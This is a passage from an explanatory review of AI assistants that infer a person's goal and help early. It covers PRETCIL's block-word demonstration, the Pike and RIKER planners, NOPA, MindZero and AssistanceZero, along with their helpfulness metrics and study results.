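1. The person acts, and the assistant records the action. In the 2019 game this was easy, because each key press or mouse click corresponded to one action. A robot would have to work out the action from its sensors.
2. The assistant updates its belief over goals, using Ramírez and Geffner's comparison of plan costs.
3. For each condition, it adds up the probabilities of the goals that include it.
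4. It keeps the conditions whose total is at least τ.
5. A planner searches for a joint plan, a sequence of actions for both the person and the assistant that makes all of these conditions true.
6. The assistant carries out its own next action in the joint plan.
7. It compares the person's next action with the one in the plan. If they match, it carries on with the plan. If they don't, it may have misjudged the goal, so it goes back to step 2.

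The person never sees the joint plan and hasn't agreed to it. Freedman and Fukunaga call it "optimistic" for this reason, and step 7 includes a check because people often don't follow the plan. PRETCIL lets people act as they like and never asks, while other designs avoid the problem by restricting the person or by asking. Freedman and Zilberstein describe a factory robot, by Levine and Williams, that follows a worker through plans prepared in advance and supplies a screw when the worker picks up the screwdriver. They also describe one by Geib and colleagues that asks permission before taking over part of a task.

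All of this depends on the belief from step 2, which can be badly off early in a task. Freedman and Fukunaga argue that comparing plan costs favours goals with short plans, so that a person starting a long recipe looks at first like someone making a snack. They propose a temporary correction to the prior:

P_t(G) ∝ P(G) · exp(γ · f(G, t))

The function f is larger for goals with longer plans and shrinks as time t passes, and γ sets the strength of the correction. A simple choice for f is the plan's cost minus the number of steps so far, with a minimum of zero. Suppose two equally likely goals need 4 and 10 actions, and γ is 0.1. After one step, the corrected prior gives the longer one a probability of 0.65, and by the tenth step the two are equally likely again. Freedman and Fukunaga also suggest multiplying the likelihood by the number of equally good plans, which would address the weakness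 of considering only one plan. They left testing both changes for later.

People also make mistakes. Freedman (2022) notes in *AI-HRI Brings New Dimensions to Human-Aware Design for Human-Aware AI* that the 2017 method has a setting for how far from optimal a person's actions tend to be, so that one slip doesn't rule out their true goal. Fern and Tadepalli's rule for making offers has no such protection.

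Speed is another difficulty, because the belief update needs two planner runs per goal. With six candidate goals, the assistant needs twelve runs before it can start planning its response. Freedman suggests saving time by searching for several goals in a single run.

### Spelling "mother" or "father"

The 2019 demonstration used Block Words, a version of a standard toy problem in planning. Stacks of lettered blocks stand on a table, and the aim is to build one stack that spells a word from top to bottom. The person and the assistant take turns picking up the top block of a stack, putting down the block they are holding, or passing. Each can hold only one block at a time.

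A word is a list of conditions about which block sits on which. For "mother" these are m on o, o on t, t on h, h on e, and e on r. Let there be one block for each of the letters m, o, t, h, e, r, f and a, and let the assistant's belief be 0.45 for "mother", 0.35 for "father" and 0.20 for "metro". The necessities are then:

| Conditions | Words that include them | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| t on h, h on e, e on r | "mother", "father" | 0.80 |
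| m on o, o on t | "mother" | 0.45 |
| f on a, a on t | "father" | 0.35 |
| m on e, e on t, t on r, r on o | "metro" | 0.20 |

With τ at 0.6, only the top row passes, so the assistant sets out to build "ther", the lower part of both "mother" and "father". If all the blocks are on the table and it is the assistant's turn, the shortest joint plan takes seven turns. The assistant picks up e, the person picks up h, the assistant puts e on r, and the person puts h on e. The assistant then picks up t, the person has a free turn, and the assistant puts t on h. If the person picks up f instead of h, the plan no longer matches what the person is doing, and the assistant reconsiders. Only "father" uses an f, so the probability of "father" should rise.

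When τ is 0.9, nothing passes the threshold, so the assistant has nothing to do. Freedman, Fung and colleagues note that "mother" and "father" can have a combined probability of 0.8 and still produce no intermediate goal.

With τ at 0.4, the first two rows pass, and together they spell "mother". The assistant has committed to that word early, even though it estimates a 55% probability that the person wants something else. The loop doesn't flag this, because the planner receives a list of conditions either way.

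With τ at 0.3, the conditions for "father" also pass. The intermediate goal then requires both o and a to sit directly on the same t, which no plan can achieve, so the assistant passes its turn. The person sees the same behaviour as with τ at 0.9.

### What the threshold has to do

Setting τ above 0.5 prevents any two conditions from clashing. For example, no word puts both o and a on the same t, so the necessities of those two conditions add up to at most 1, and at most one of them can exceed 0.5.

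Larger clashes can still pass the threshold. Suppose the possible goals are the words "eat", "ate" and "tea", each with probability 1/3. Two of the three words put e on a, two put a on t, and two put t on e, so each of these conditions has a necessity of 2/3. All three pass at τ = 0.6, but together they form a loop, which is impossible in a stack. A planner would have to check all the conditions together to catch this.

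The threshold τ also determines when the assistant commits to a single goal, because all of a word's conditions pass as soon as that word's probability reaches τ. At τ = 0.6, the assistant will build "ther" while "mother" is at 0.45, and add the o and the m once "mother" reaches 0.6. It behaves much like a predict-then-act assistant with the same threshold, except that it does shared work while it waits.

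How high τ should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the assistant builds "ther" by itself and the person wants "mother" or "father", it saves them six actions, picking up and putting down three blocks. If they want "metro", they need six extra actions to take t, h and e off the r before they can use it. Horvitz's formula gives a break-even probability of 6 / (6 + 6), or 0.5, so at 0.8 the assistant should build. A loss of trust would make a mistake worse, but it would have to be as bad as eighteen more wasted actions to raise the break-even probability to 0.8.

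Some mistakes are much harder to undo than stacking the wrong blocks. PRETCIL uses the same confidence threshold, τ, for every condition, so in a kitchen it would need to be as confident to take out the blender as to purée the berries. A designer could instead set each condition's threshold according to how hard that condition is to reverse.

### Fifteen people at a conference

Freedman, Fung and colleagues showed PRETCIL at the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling in July 2019, where about fifteen attendees played or watched over an hour. Each player announced a word and made the first move, but the assistant received only key presses and mouse clicks, so it still had to infer the word. This was a demonstration rather than an experiment, and Freedman, Fung and colleagues report only general impressions and feedback, without scores or a comparison system.

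Contradictory goals like the "mother" and "father" one did occur. The assistant couldn't find a plan, so it passed its turn and seemed less helpful. Freedman, Fung and colleagues partly blame the convention that a goal is a list of conditions that must all hold, since each added condition is another chance for a contradiction. They ask whether a planner could instead satisfy as many of the conditions as possible. In the example at τ = 0.3, though, the planner would drop just one of the two conditions about the t. The remaining conditions would spell either "mother" or "father" in full, so the assistant would commit early to one word instead of doing nothing.

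They also had to choose how many turns the person would get before the assistant joined in. With no head start, the assistant had seen so little that many words seemed about equally likely. If six words are at 1/6 each, even a condition that two of them share has a necessity of only 1/3, which is below a reasonable τ, so the assistant has nothing to do. At other times the belief settled on a few words with little in common, and the assistant worked on conditions that belonged to the wrong word, so its moves made no sense to the players. One more observation would often have ruled that word out. But if the head start was too long, the players had already done so much that the help was less useful. Freedman, Fung and colleagues don't report a setting that worked well for everyone.

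Wrong moves also made the recogniser less accurate. PRETCIL records its own actions as observations, as though the person had taken them. If it mistakenly puts a on t, that move can count as evidence for "father" and make the next mistake more likely. Ignoring the assistant's moves wouldn't work either, because they change the stacks and therefore what the person does next.

A few games failed completely. The assistant picked up a block that the player needed, couldn't find a plan on a later turn, and kept passing while still holding the block. The player could then no longer spell the word, which is worse than having no assistant and would score minus infinity for helpfulness. Freedman, Fung and colleagues acknowledge that some of these players may have been trying to confuse the system, but suggest that an assistant without a plan should at least put down what it is holding so that it doesn't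 block the player while it waits.

Even when there was a joint plan, it sometimes assigned the person unnecessary steps, or steps in an unexpected order. The assistant's own moves puzzled anyone who didn't know which steps it expected the person to take. One player who saw these expected actions in the debugging output said they would have been a useful explanation. Freedman, Fung and colleagues worry that showing people the expected actions would push them to comply.

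Some players were already adapting to the system without being told to, treating the game as a puzzle and picking moves that would make their goals easy to recognise. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot relies on people doing this, so it is encouraging that some do it unprompted. But these players were visitors to a planning conference, who probably understand how a recogniser works much better than most people do. Adapting also takes effort, and Freedman, Fung and colleagues ask whether that defeats the purpose of a system meant to let people act naturally.

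Freedman later wrote in the abstract of a University of Aberdeen talk, *Towards Closed-Loop Interactive Autonomous Systems*, that PRETCIL worked mathematically and in computational tests, but "things went wrong when people interacted with an implementation". Freedman's doctoral dissertation, *Integrating Recognition and Decision Making to Close the Interaction Loop* (2020), presents the system as a first step.

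Freedman now argues for involving people throughout development instead of waiting for a finished system. One proposal builds on Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls the robot. The operator would hand the software one part of the job at a time, such as deciding which conditions to work on, and keep doing the rest. This might have revealed the problem of the held block before the demonstration. It also raises the question of what operators should do when they think the software is wrong.

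### Do different goals usually overlap?

Freedman, Fung and colleagues justify working on shared conditions partly with a general claim about goals: "It is rarely the case that different intents are mutually exclusive". They also make this claim in the short abstract that announced the demonstration. They give no evidence in either place, and the claim isn't quite the one the method depends on.

The method works when the likely goals have conditions in common, whether or not a person could achieve all of those goals. Two goals are mutually exclusive if a person can't achieve both. With only one t on the table, "mother" and "father" are mutually exclusive, but they share three of their five conditions. Baking a pie and phoning a friend aren't mutually exclusive, but progress on one doesn't help with the other. Mutually exclusive goals cause trouble mainly when τ is low enough to include conditions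 they don't share, as happened at the conference.

Everyday goals seem to share a lot of fetching and clearing at the start of the task, but the necessity score, as PRETCIL uses it, counts only conditions that must hold at the end. A finished pie and a finished smoothie may have no conditions in common, even though both require someone to rinse the berries.

The same thing can happen with the blocks. If f starts on top of t, the person has to move it whether they want "mother", "father" or "metro". But none of the words includes the condition that f is off t, so that condition's necessity is zero. At τ = 0.9 the assistant would pass its turn, even though moving f would help with all three words.

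Freedman and Fukunaga suggest a remedy that uses landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. Planners can compute landmarks, so an assistant could add up probabilities over them instead of over final conditions. This would show that moving the f is always useful. They add that a short plan towards a landmark is less likely to need replacing halfway through. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) instead describes a robot that stores many ways of achieving each possible goal and derives from them a map of which actions serve which goals. The map can include early steps like rinsing if the stored plans contain them. The robot also handles people who switch goals partway through a task.

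Working on what the candidate goals share doesn't help if the person's actual goal isn't among them. Freedman and Zilberstein point out that a recogniser which returns probabilities only compares the candidates with one another, so it has no natural way to show that none of them fits. If a player at the conference had tried to spell a word that wasn't on the list, the probabilities would still have added up to one. Some conditions could have passed τ, and the assistant would then have built "ther" as if the player's word were on the list.

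### Where the claim about trust comes from

The other justification is the warning that an assistant loses people's trust and cooperation when it helps towards a goal they haven't chosen. Freedman, Fung and colleagues cite no study for this, though they do cite Keren, Gal and Karpas in the sentence before it, on how ambiguous a person's first actions can be. The earlier abstract makes the same claim, also without a source.

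The demonstration didn't test this either. Freedman, Fung and colleagues report no measure of trust, and players couldn't compare PRETCIL with an assistant that simply helped towards the most likely word. Players found some of the wrong moves senseless, which could well lower trust. But they also found the assistant less helpful when it did nothing, which is more common with a high τ, so caution might damage trust too. Some players seemed willing to work with the assistant, since they made an extra effort to cooperate by choosing moves that would help the recogniser.

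In their later paper on helpfulness, Freedman, Levine and colleagues again describe trust and helpfulness as linked, but they ran PRETCIL only with simulated people and left tests with real people to future work.

Without measuring the loss of trust, a designer can't tell how much weight to give it when setting τ. A τ of about 0.5 suits the block game if the loss is small, but if it is large, the assistant should wait until it is surer before working on "ther". The necessities method alone doesn't remove the risk, because with τ at 0.4 it spells out a word that the person probably doesn't want.

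The warning may also be meant for people who haven't decided yet, but the demonstration included none, since every player had announced a word before the first move.

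## How simulated planners trade early action against wrong guesses

Researchers can run simulated people through the same task hundreds of times and measure how much work an assistant saves or adds, although simulated people can't lose trust in the assistant. The planners in these simulations differ mainly in how soon they act and how many possible goals they consider.

### Three ways to score help

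The blueberry pie that Freedman, Levine and colleagues describe takes 9 steps alone and 6 with the robot, so the robot's helpfulness is 3. Saving three steps matters more in a 9-step job than in a 90-step one, so relative helpfulness divides the saving by the cost for the person alone:

relative helpfulness = (cost alone − cost together) / cost alone

For the pie this is 3/9, or one third. A robot that already had a finished pie to hand would score 1.

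Normalised helpfulness divides the saving by the largest saving the pair could have made. If 6 steps is the best the pair can do, the robot in the example scores 1. If the robot joined late and the pie took 8 steps, its relative helpfulness would be 1/9 and its normalised helpfulness 1/3. The normalised score is better for comparing assistants across tasks because some tasks leave much more room for help than others.

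All three scores can be negative or even minus infinity, but none of them shows why. A robot that keeps dropping the flour can get the same score as one that guesses the wrong dish.

The scores also depend on what the planner tries to minimise. Planners usually add up everybody's actions, so a robot that took over half of a ten-action job would save nothing. If only the person's effort counted, the robot would get the top score by doing everything itself. Freedman, Levine and colleagues count elapsed steps in their simulated kitchen, so working in parallel is a saving. They also suggest including preferences, for example by penalising roads that a delivery driver dislikes.

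### When watching first costs nothing

Freedman, Levine and colleagues tested the scores in Foodworld, a version of the blocks game in which the blocks are food and utensils. A pan, butter, dough, blueberries and sugar, stacked in that order, make a blueberry pie. The person and the robot can each hold one item, and both can act in the same step. Foodworld has twelve items, six dishes and two starting layouts, one organised and one cluttered.

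In the organised kitchen, making the pie takes 10 steps alone and 6 together, a relative helpfulness of 0.4. Freedman, Levine and colleagues ran PRETCIL as the assistant without telling it the dish. It watched a simulated person work for two steps, identified the pie, and joined in. The pair still finished in six steps, so watching did not delay them.

This was possible because the robot had two spare turns. Two agents have twelve turns in six steps, and a person alone needs only ten actions. In the cluttered kitchen, the same pie takes 16 steps alone and 8 together, which leaves no spare turns if the pair needs as many actions as one person does. Watching for two steps would probably delay the pie.

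By the same count, five of the six dishes leave two spare turns in the organised kitchen, but only two dishes do in the cluttered one. The robot's help is also more useful in the cluttered kitchen, where it can unpile items the person would otherwise have to move. Relative helpfulness is higher there for every dish except the cake, which scores 0.5 in both. Waiting may therefore do the most harm where help is most useful. The wait that did no harm is a single example, with a simulated person who planned efficiently and whose goal was probably easy to infer.

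### Keeping at least one team plan possible

Levine also built two planners that decide when a robot should act on what it has seen. Levine and Williams (2018) introduced the first, Pike, in *Watching and Acting Together*. Pike starts from a team plan prepared in advance, with branches for the choices open to the person and the robot.

In one example with Pike, Alice has seven minutes to get breakfast. She picks up a mug or a glass, a robot fetches coffee grounds or juice, and Alice makes her drink. She then has either a bagel with cream cheese or cereal with milk. Before anyone starts, Pike works out which choices fit together. Coffee needs the mug and the grounds, and both making coffee and toasting a bagel would take more than seven minutes.

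If Alice picks up the mug, only coffee and cereal are left, so the robot fetches the grounds and later the milk. If she picks up the glass, she must want juice, but she still has time for either cereal or a bagel. The robot can bring the juice without choosing a food yet. If her cat then knocks the toaster onto the floor, she can no longer have the bagel, so the robot gets the milk.

Pike lets the robot make a choice only if at least one complete team plan can still follow. This ensures the team can still finish some plan, but it doesn't keep every goal available to the person. If the robot fetched the juice before Alice had touched anything, the plan with the glass and the juice would remain, so the rule would allow it, even though Alice could no longer have coffee. Levine and Williams treat the person and the robot as equal partners who can each narrow the other's choices. That is reasonable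 for a factory team, but it gives little protection to someone who hasn't decided what to drink.

Levine and Williams compared Pike with a planner adapted from an older system called Kirk. Before the task starts, this planner guesses one workable set of choices for the person and plans around it. If the person does something else, it has to recover and replan. Each of the 2,000 simulated problems was a series of choices in which the person picked one of two or three activities and the robot had to pick the matching one.

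Pike never had to replan, and it finished 13.4% faster on average. Most of the difference was recovery time. For example, a robot that has wrongly picked up the coffee grounds has to put them down before it can pick up the juice. Levine and Williams set the recovery time at half the minimum duration of the mistaken activity. Without it, Pike would be only 2.2% faster.

The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on an assumed number. The problems also suited Pike, because the person always chose before the robot had to, so the robot lost nothing by waiting for that choice. The guesser used any workable guess, and would presumably have made fewer mistakes if it had used a belief over goals to pick the most likely one.

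Pike has also run on real robots. In one demonstration, a robot helped a worker assemble part of an aeroplane wing. It fetched a fastener if the worker picked up the pliers, fetched the pliers if the worker picked up a fastener, and stayed idle if the worker picked up both. Levine and Williams left a user study for future work. In a separate test on 500 random problems, Pike failed to finish preparing its plan within 30 minutes in about a quarter of cases.

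### Setting a limit on the risk of failure

Pike treats every workable choice alike, however unlikely the person is to make it. Levine's doctoral thesis, *Risk-bounded coordination of human-robot teams through concurrent intent recognition and adaptation* (2019), adds probabilities. Its planner, RIKER, estimates how likely the person is to make each choice and aims to keep the probability that the team fails its task at or below Δ, a limit between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. RIKER can also ask a question to reduce its uncertainty, or warn the person that the task is likely to fail.

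At a low Δ, the robot's safest choice is often to do nothing unless it is sure it can help. At a high Δ, it acts sooner, on weaker evidence. The limit applies to the whole task, whereas the threshold in the necessities method applies to each condition separately.

Freedman, Levine and colleagues tested RIKER on another simulated breakfast, in which the person wanted oatmeal, cold cereal or waffles with equal probability. The robot could start at once or wait briefly to see some of the person's actions. They varied Δ and ran 50 simulations at each setting, 2,100 in all.

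Average relative helpfulness fell as RIKER became more cautious, with a drop near Δ = 0.5. Bolder settings scored higher but also failed more often, for example when the robot guessed the wrong breakfast and acted too early.

Each run stopped when the team failed, so these results don't show that boldness is better overall. A real robot that had started on the waffles would have to clear them away and begin again, and the average doesn't include that work. It's also unclear whether the average includes the failed runs, because Freedman, Levine and colleagues describe scoring them up to the point of failure, but the title of their graph refers only to successful runs.

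Counting only successful runs can make early action look much better than it is. In a made-up example, a robot that starts at once saves 50% of the work if it guesses right, while one that waits always saves 30%. Among successful runs, starting at once looks better. But if only one guess in three is right and a wrong guess saves nothing, starting at once saves about 17% on average. If a wrong guess adds 20% to the work, the average saving drops to about 3%. Freedman, Levine and colleagues also expect that letting runs continue after a failure could lower the scores.

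Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) limit risk in another way in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*. Their robot predicts a set of goals the person might have, using a statistical method to calibrate the risk. If the set contains more than one goal and the ambiguity could harm the task, the robot asks for help. In their example, the robot has to sort a carrot after seeing the person sort other items, and two ways of sorting still fit what it saw.

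### Choosing the most valuable subgoal

RIKER and Pike need somebody to write out the possible plans, but a home has too many for that. In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built an assistant for simulated apartments in which a person might be laying a table, loading a dishwasher, stocking a fridge, preparing a meal or getting snacks. Loading the dishwasher alone has 315 versions, depending on which items the person wants to put in and how many.

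NOPA samples 20 possible goals rather than calculating a probability for every goal. A neural network proposes them based on how the apartment has changed, and some may be the same. For each one, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps. If the person does something that isn't in the predicted plan, NOPA throws that sample out. When none are left, or the 15 steps are up, it draws 20 more.

It then looks for something useful to do. The candidates are all the conditions that appear in the sampled goals or along the predicted plans, such as a plate being on the kitchen table or in the person's hand. NOPA gives each condition e a score:

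V(e) = p(e) · max(L_person − L_assistant, 0) − L_assistant − 5 · D

Here p(e) is the share of samples that include the condition, and L_person and L_assistant are the numbers of steps the person and the assistant would each need to bring it about. The first term is the time the assistant can expect to save, and the second is its own effort. D is the change in disorder, which is the apartment's distance from its original state afterwards minus its distance now. Puig and colleagues used the weights 1, 1 and 5 in their experiments.

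Suppose the assistant is holding a plate, and the samples agree that the person is laying a table but are split evenly between the kitchen table and the coffee table. With some made-up distances, the scores might be:

| What to do with the plate | Share of samples | Person's steps | Assistant's steps | Change in disorder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand it to the person | 1 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
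| Put it on the kitchen table | 0.5 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Put it back in the cupboard | 1 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

The assistant hands the person the plate. They will need it in their hand first whichever table they are laying, so every sample includes that condition. Putting the plate on the kitchen table would be wrong half the time. If the person then walked to the kitchen table and every sample had that table as the goal, putting the plate there would score 9, and the assistant would do it itself.

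If the assistant is holding a plate and the person turns out to need no more, handing it over saves them no work, and the best choice is to put it back. NOPA therefore includes conditions from the start of the task among its candidates. In one run, the assistant returned a spare fork after working out that the table had enough forks.

NOPA's list covers steps along the way as well as final conditions, so it can find shared work that the necessities method misses. It also has no fixed threshold, so a condition that few samples include can be chosen if the assistant could save a lot of time by bringing it about. This allows some quite speculative help. When a condition appears only in a sampled goal, and not in the next 15 predicted steps, NOPA sets the person's time to reach it at 100 steps. With the weights above, a ten-step errand that adds one unit of disorder has a positive score once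 more than a sixth of the samples include its result. The score has no separate penalty for annoying the person.

### How NOPA performed

Puig and colleagues report speedup, which they calculate by dividing the time the person takes alone by the time the pair takes, then subtracting 1. The pie that takes 9 steps alone and 6 with help has a speedup of 0.5, or 50%, which is the same saving as a relative helpfulness of one third.

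NOPA was tested on 100 tasks in two apartments that hadn't appeared in its training. An assistant that knew the goal from the start had a speedup of 1.29. By the formula, the pair worked 2.29 times as fast as the person alone, which is a lot for one helper. If 1.29 is instead the plain ratio of the two times, the pair took about 22% less time.

Among the assistants that didn't know the goal, NOPA gave the largest speedup. It beat one that planned for the single most likely goal, and its lead was larger when the neural network that recognised goals had trained on 300 example tasks instead of 6,000. Planning for several goals seems to matter more when the goal recogniser is weak.

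Another assistant ignored what the person did, sampled goals at random, and worked on the subgoal most common among them, which gave little speedup. Work that many conceivable goals share isn't necessarily useful for the few that the person is likely to have. Removing NOPA's ability to put things back made it only slightly slower, but caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment.

Puig and colleagues also had ten people control the person in the simulation. Across 40 trials, which measured speed but not trust, participants worked alone or with one of three assistants, without knowing which. NOPA again did better than the assistant that followed the most likely goal and the one that followed a random goal. Its speedup with people didn't differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated person on the same ten tasks, though a comparison on so few tasks could easily miss a moderate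 difference.

### Several hypotheses or one

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) kept NOPA's method of choosing what to do but replaced its goal recogniser with a small language model. In the household tasks, the model lists ten possible goals with a probability for each. It learned to do this without labelled examples of people's goals, which are expensive to collect. During training, it earned a higher reward when its proposed goals were plausible household tasks and made the observed actions likely, plus a bonus for spreading its probability over several goals.

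On 16 simulated household tasks, the best version gave a speedup of 19.1%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% |
| Without the check that goals are plausible | 17.0% |
| One goal instead of several | 10.3% |
| Without the bonus for spreading probability | 5.2% |
| Helping towards a random goal | −2.2% |

With the same planner choosing the actions, naming a single goal roughly halved the benefit. This is the most direct evidence in these simulations that committing early makes help less effective. The version without the bonus did even worse, although it could still list several goals. Zhang, Lu and colleagues explain that without the bonus, the model tends to become overconfident in one goal too early. An assistant therefore gains little from listing alternatives if it gives nearly all the probability to the first.

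Helping towards a random goal did surprisingly little damage. Most of these tasks involve moving things around an apartment, so the assistant can put a wrongly fetched plate back. The damage would probably be greater in a task with steps that can't be undone. The benefits of training varied with the language model, and a version built on a different small model reached only 4.3%.

Changing goals too often is also a problem. In a simpler grid puzzle, where the person wants to put two of eight coloured objects side by side, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup. Their guesses changed so often that the assistant kept turning round and never picked anything up before the task ended. MindZero's speedup in the puzzle was 23% to 24.5%, but the comparison wasn't quite fair because Zhang, Lu and colleagues gave only MindZero the hint that the person would fetch the nearer object first.

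Twelve students also tested the household assistants on four tasks in a simulated apartment. MindZero gave an average speedup of 19.7% and Gemini 3 Flash gave 23.4%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Without the extra training, the small model behind MindZero gave only 2.6% and slowed people down on two of the four tasks. On one of them, people needed 47 steps alone and 58 with its help. The averages are rough because there were only four tasks, but the slowdowns show that an assistant with poor goal recognition can leave real people worse off than no assistant.

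### Other recent planners

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a planner that infers a person's goal from what they do and what they have said. In its example, a cook mentions wanting a quick Italian dinner and starts boiling water. The robot fetches pasta, which suits several dishes, and asks whether the cook wants red or white sauce only when the next step depends on the answer. The planner asks a question when the information it expects to gain is worth the interruption. It made significantly fewer mistakes than the systems it was compared with, and its predictions were more stable.

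*I've Changed My Mind* gives the example of a robot guiding a pedestrian. The robot chooses routes that suit the most likely destination but pass through junctions where the person's turn will help show where they want to go. If the person unexpectedly turns towards a café, the robot treats this as a change of goal and updates its belief about their destination.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* also tracks many candidate goals, but its robot arm helps only with the most likely one. A wrong guess is less risky there than in the simulated apartments, because the person steers the arm in real time and can override its help.

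## How simulated learning assistants postpone the choice and keep options open

NOPA and the necessities method follow explicit rules for finding work that several goals share. An assistant without such a rule can also do this work, because its plans account for learning more about the goal later. Researchers study this mainly in assistance games, in which the person and the assistant share a reward that only the person knows. Fern and Tadepalli's hidden-goal model is an early example.

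### Making the crust before asking about the filling

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) compares assistance games with a more common design called reward learning. Rohin Shah, its first author, explained the comparison on the podcast TalkRL. A reward-learning robot has one part that works out what the person wants and a second part that acts on the answer. The answer can be a set of probabilities, but once the second part takes over, it can't ask questions or count on learning more. In an assistance game, a single system does both jobs, so asking a question is an action like any other, and the assistant can plan to do it later.

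Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks her about the filling, and finishes the pie. A reward-learning robot can't form this plan because its second part, which acts on the learned reward, can't ask questions.

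Nobody has to program the assistance robot to postpone the choice. To see why, suppose that the crust takes an hour, and filling and baking the pie takes another. The right pie is worth 10 and a wrong one 2, and every hour that Alice has to wait after getting home costs 2. If the fillings are equally likely, the robot's main plans have these average values:

| Plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| Guess a filling and have the pie ready when Alice gets home | 4.7 |
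| Do nothing until Alice gets home, then ask and make the whole pie | 6 |
| Make the crust, ask Alice, then fill and bake the pie | 8 |

The robot picks the third plan because it has the highest average. Making the crust early saves an hour whichever filling Alice wants. Adding a filling early saves another hour if the guess is right but ruins the pie if it is wrong. Compared with the third plan, guessing gains 2 or loses 6, so by Horvitz's formula the robot should guess only if it is at least 75% sure of the filling. If Alice nearly always wanted apple, the same robot would bake an apple pie without asking.

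The robot also has to expect an answer for postponing to make sense. If it could never reach Alice, it would gain nothing by stopping after the crust. A robot using hindsight optimisation would also start with the crust, but it would never ask about the filling, so it could keep waiting beside the finished crust if Alice didn't mention it.

Shah describes two other advantages of combining learning and acting. First, the robot can ask only questions that affect its plans, whereas a robot that tries to learn everything about Alice's preferences before acting might ask what colour she would paint her house, or where she would hide if aliens landed. Second, the robot can learn from what people do during the task. It might start by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, notice someone collecting ingredients for a pie, and fetch the mixing bowl.

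The paper also considers a compromise in which the robot alternates between, say, ten steps of learning and ten steps of acting. According to Shah, this doesn't work because the learning and acting parts still don't communicate, so the part that makes the crust can't plan around a question the robot will ask while learning.

These arguments are about a perfect assistant. Shah says the paper doesn't cover how to build one, and that keeping track of every reward Alice might have takes far too much computation. The arguments don't show whether an assistant could learn to behave this way in a large task.

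### A building assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

The first trained assistants worked in very small worlds. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two agents moved around a grid of objects, scoring a point for each object of the right kind and losing one for each of the wrong kind. Only one agent knew which kind was right. By the end of training, the other was earning nearly all the points, so it had learned to work out the task and then do it alone.

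Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a much harder task. The assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks, but only the person can see the plan of the finished house. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each either empty or filled with one of nine types of block. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while most earlier assistance games had ten or fewer. Each correct change to the grid scores 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1, whether the person or the assistant makes it.

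The assistant can do some of the work while knowing little about the goal. For example, it can dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it. It needs much more specific information to add the final decorations.

PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did badly because it had to learn both to recognise the goal and to act on it from the same unreliable signal. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. An assistant can therefore become far too cautious even if nobody sets a high threshold for acting.

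AssistanceZero separates the two problems. A neural network makes the predictions, and a search based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, uses them to choose an action:

1. From everything that has happened so far, the network estimates which type of block belongs at each location.
2. It also predicts what the person will do next.
3. The search tries out an action for the assistant in simulation, together with a likely action for the person.
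4. The network updates its estimates as though those actions had really happened, and the search uses the new estimates to score the result.
5. The search repeats this for many possible sequences of actions, and the assistant takes one that leads to good results on average.

Step 4 can give the assistant a reason to wait. If the person's next block is likely to reveal the height of a wall, the search can account for the fact that the assistant will soon know more. Unlike hindsight optimisation, this search estimates how much the assistant will learn.

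The network's estimates are very similar to Freedman and Fukunaga's necessity score. The probability that a location should hold stone is the total probability of all the houses with stone there. If that probability is q, placing the stone scores 2q − 1 on average, so an assistant that considers only the immediate score places it when q is above 0.5. This threshold comes from the reward, whereas a designer has to choose τ. Early in the game, most blocks that pass the threshold are shared by many of the likely houses.

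Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that resemble common methods for language models. The first learned to predict a builder's actions and acted only when it was confident about the next one, much like autocomplete. The second had the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human helper. All of them worked with the same simulated person on 1,000 houses:

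| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The first assistant may have done poorly because it predicts actions instead of goals. People can dig the same foundation in many different orders, so the next block is hard to predict even when every block clearly has to go. The comparison with the second assistant is less fair, since it learned from only about nine recorded games with the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test a version trained on people's ratings of its actions, the way most chatbots are trained, because a single step to the left or right is hard to judge by itself.

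How well the assistants did also depended on the simulated person they trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried simulated people who planned almost perfectly, but these predicted real players' actions poorly. The simulated people finished around 80% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. A simulated person who imitated real players and also planned ahead finished 26%, and assistants trained with this kind of partner generally did best. Goal recognisers that assume near-optimal behaviour could have similar trouble with real people.

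Real people then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with the human expert, in random order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert.

Participants particularly liked the way AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one example, it built the walls one block too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks, and it removed the rest. Wrong help doesn't seem to have spoiled the interaction when one action was enough to correct it. But mistakes in Minecraft are easy to fix, because players can break a misplaced block and put down another. The score also has no extra penalty for actions that can't be undone, so we can't learn much from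 these results about assistants that might take such actions, like puréeing berries.

### Helping someone who hasn't decided

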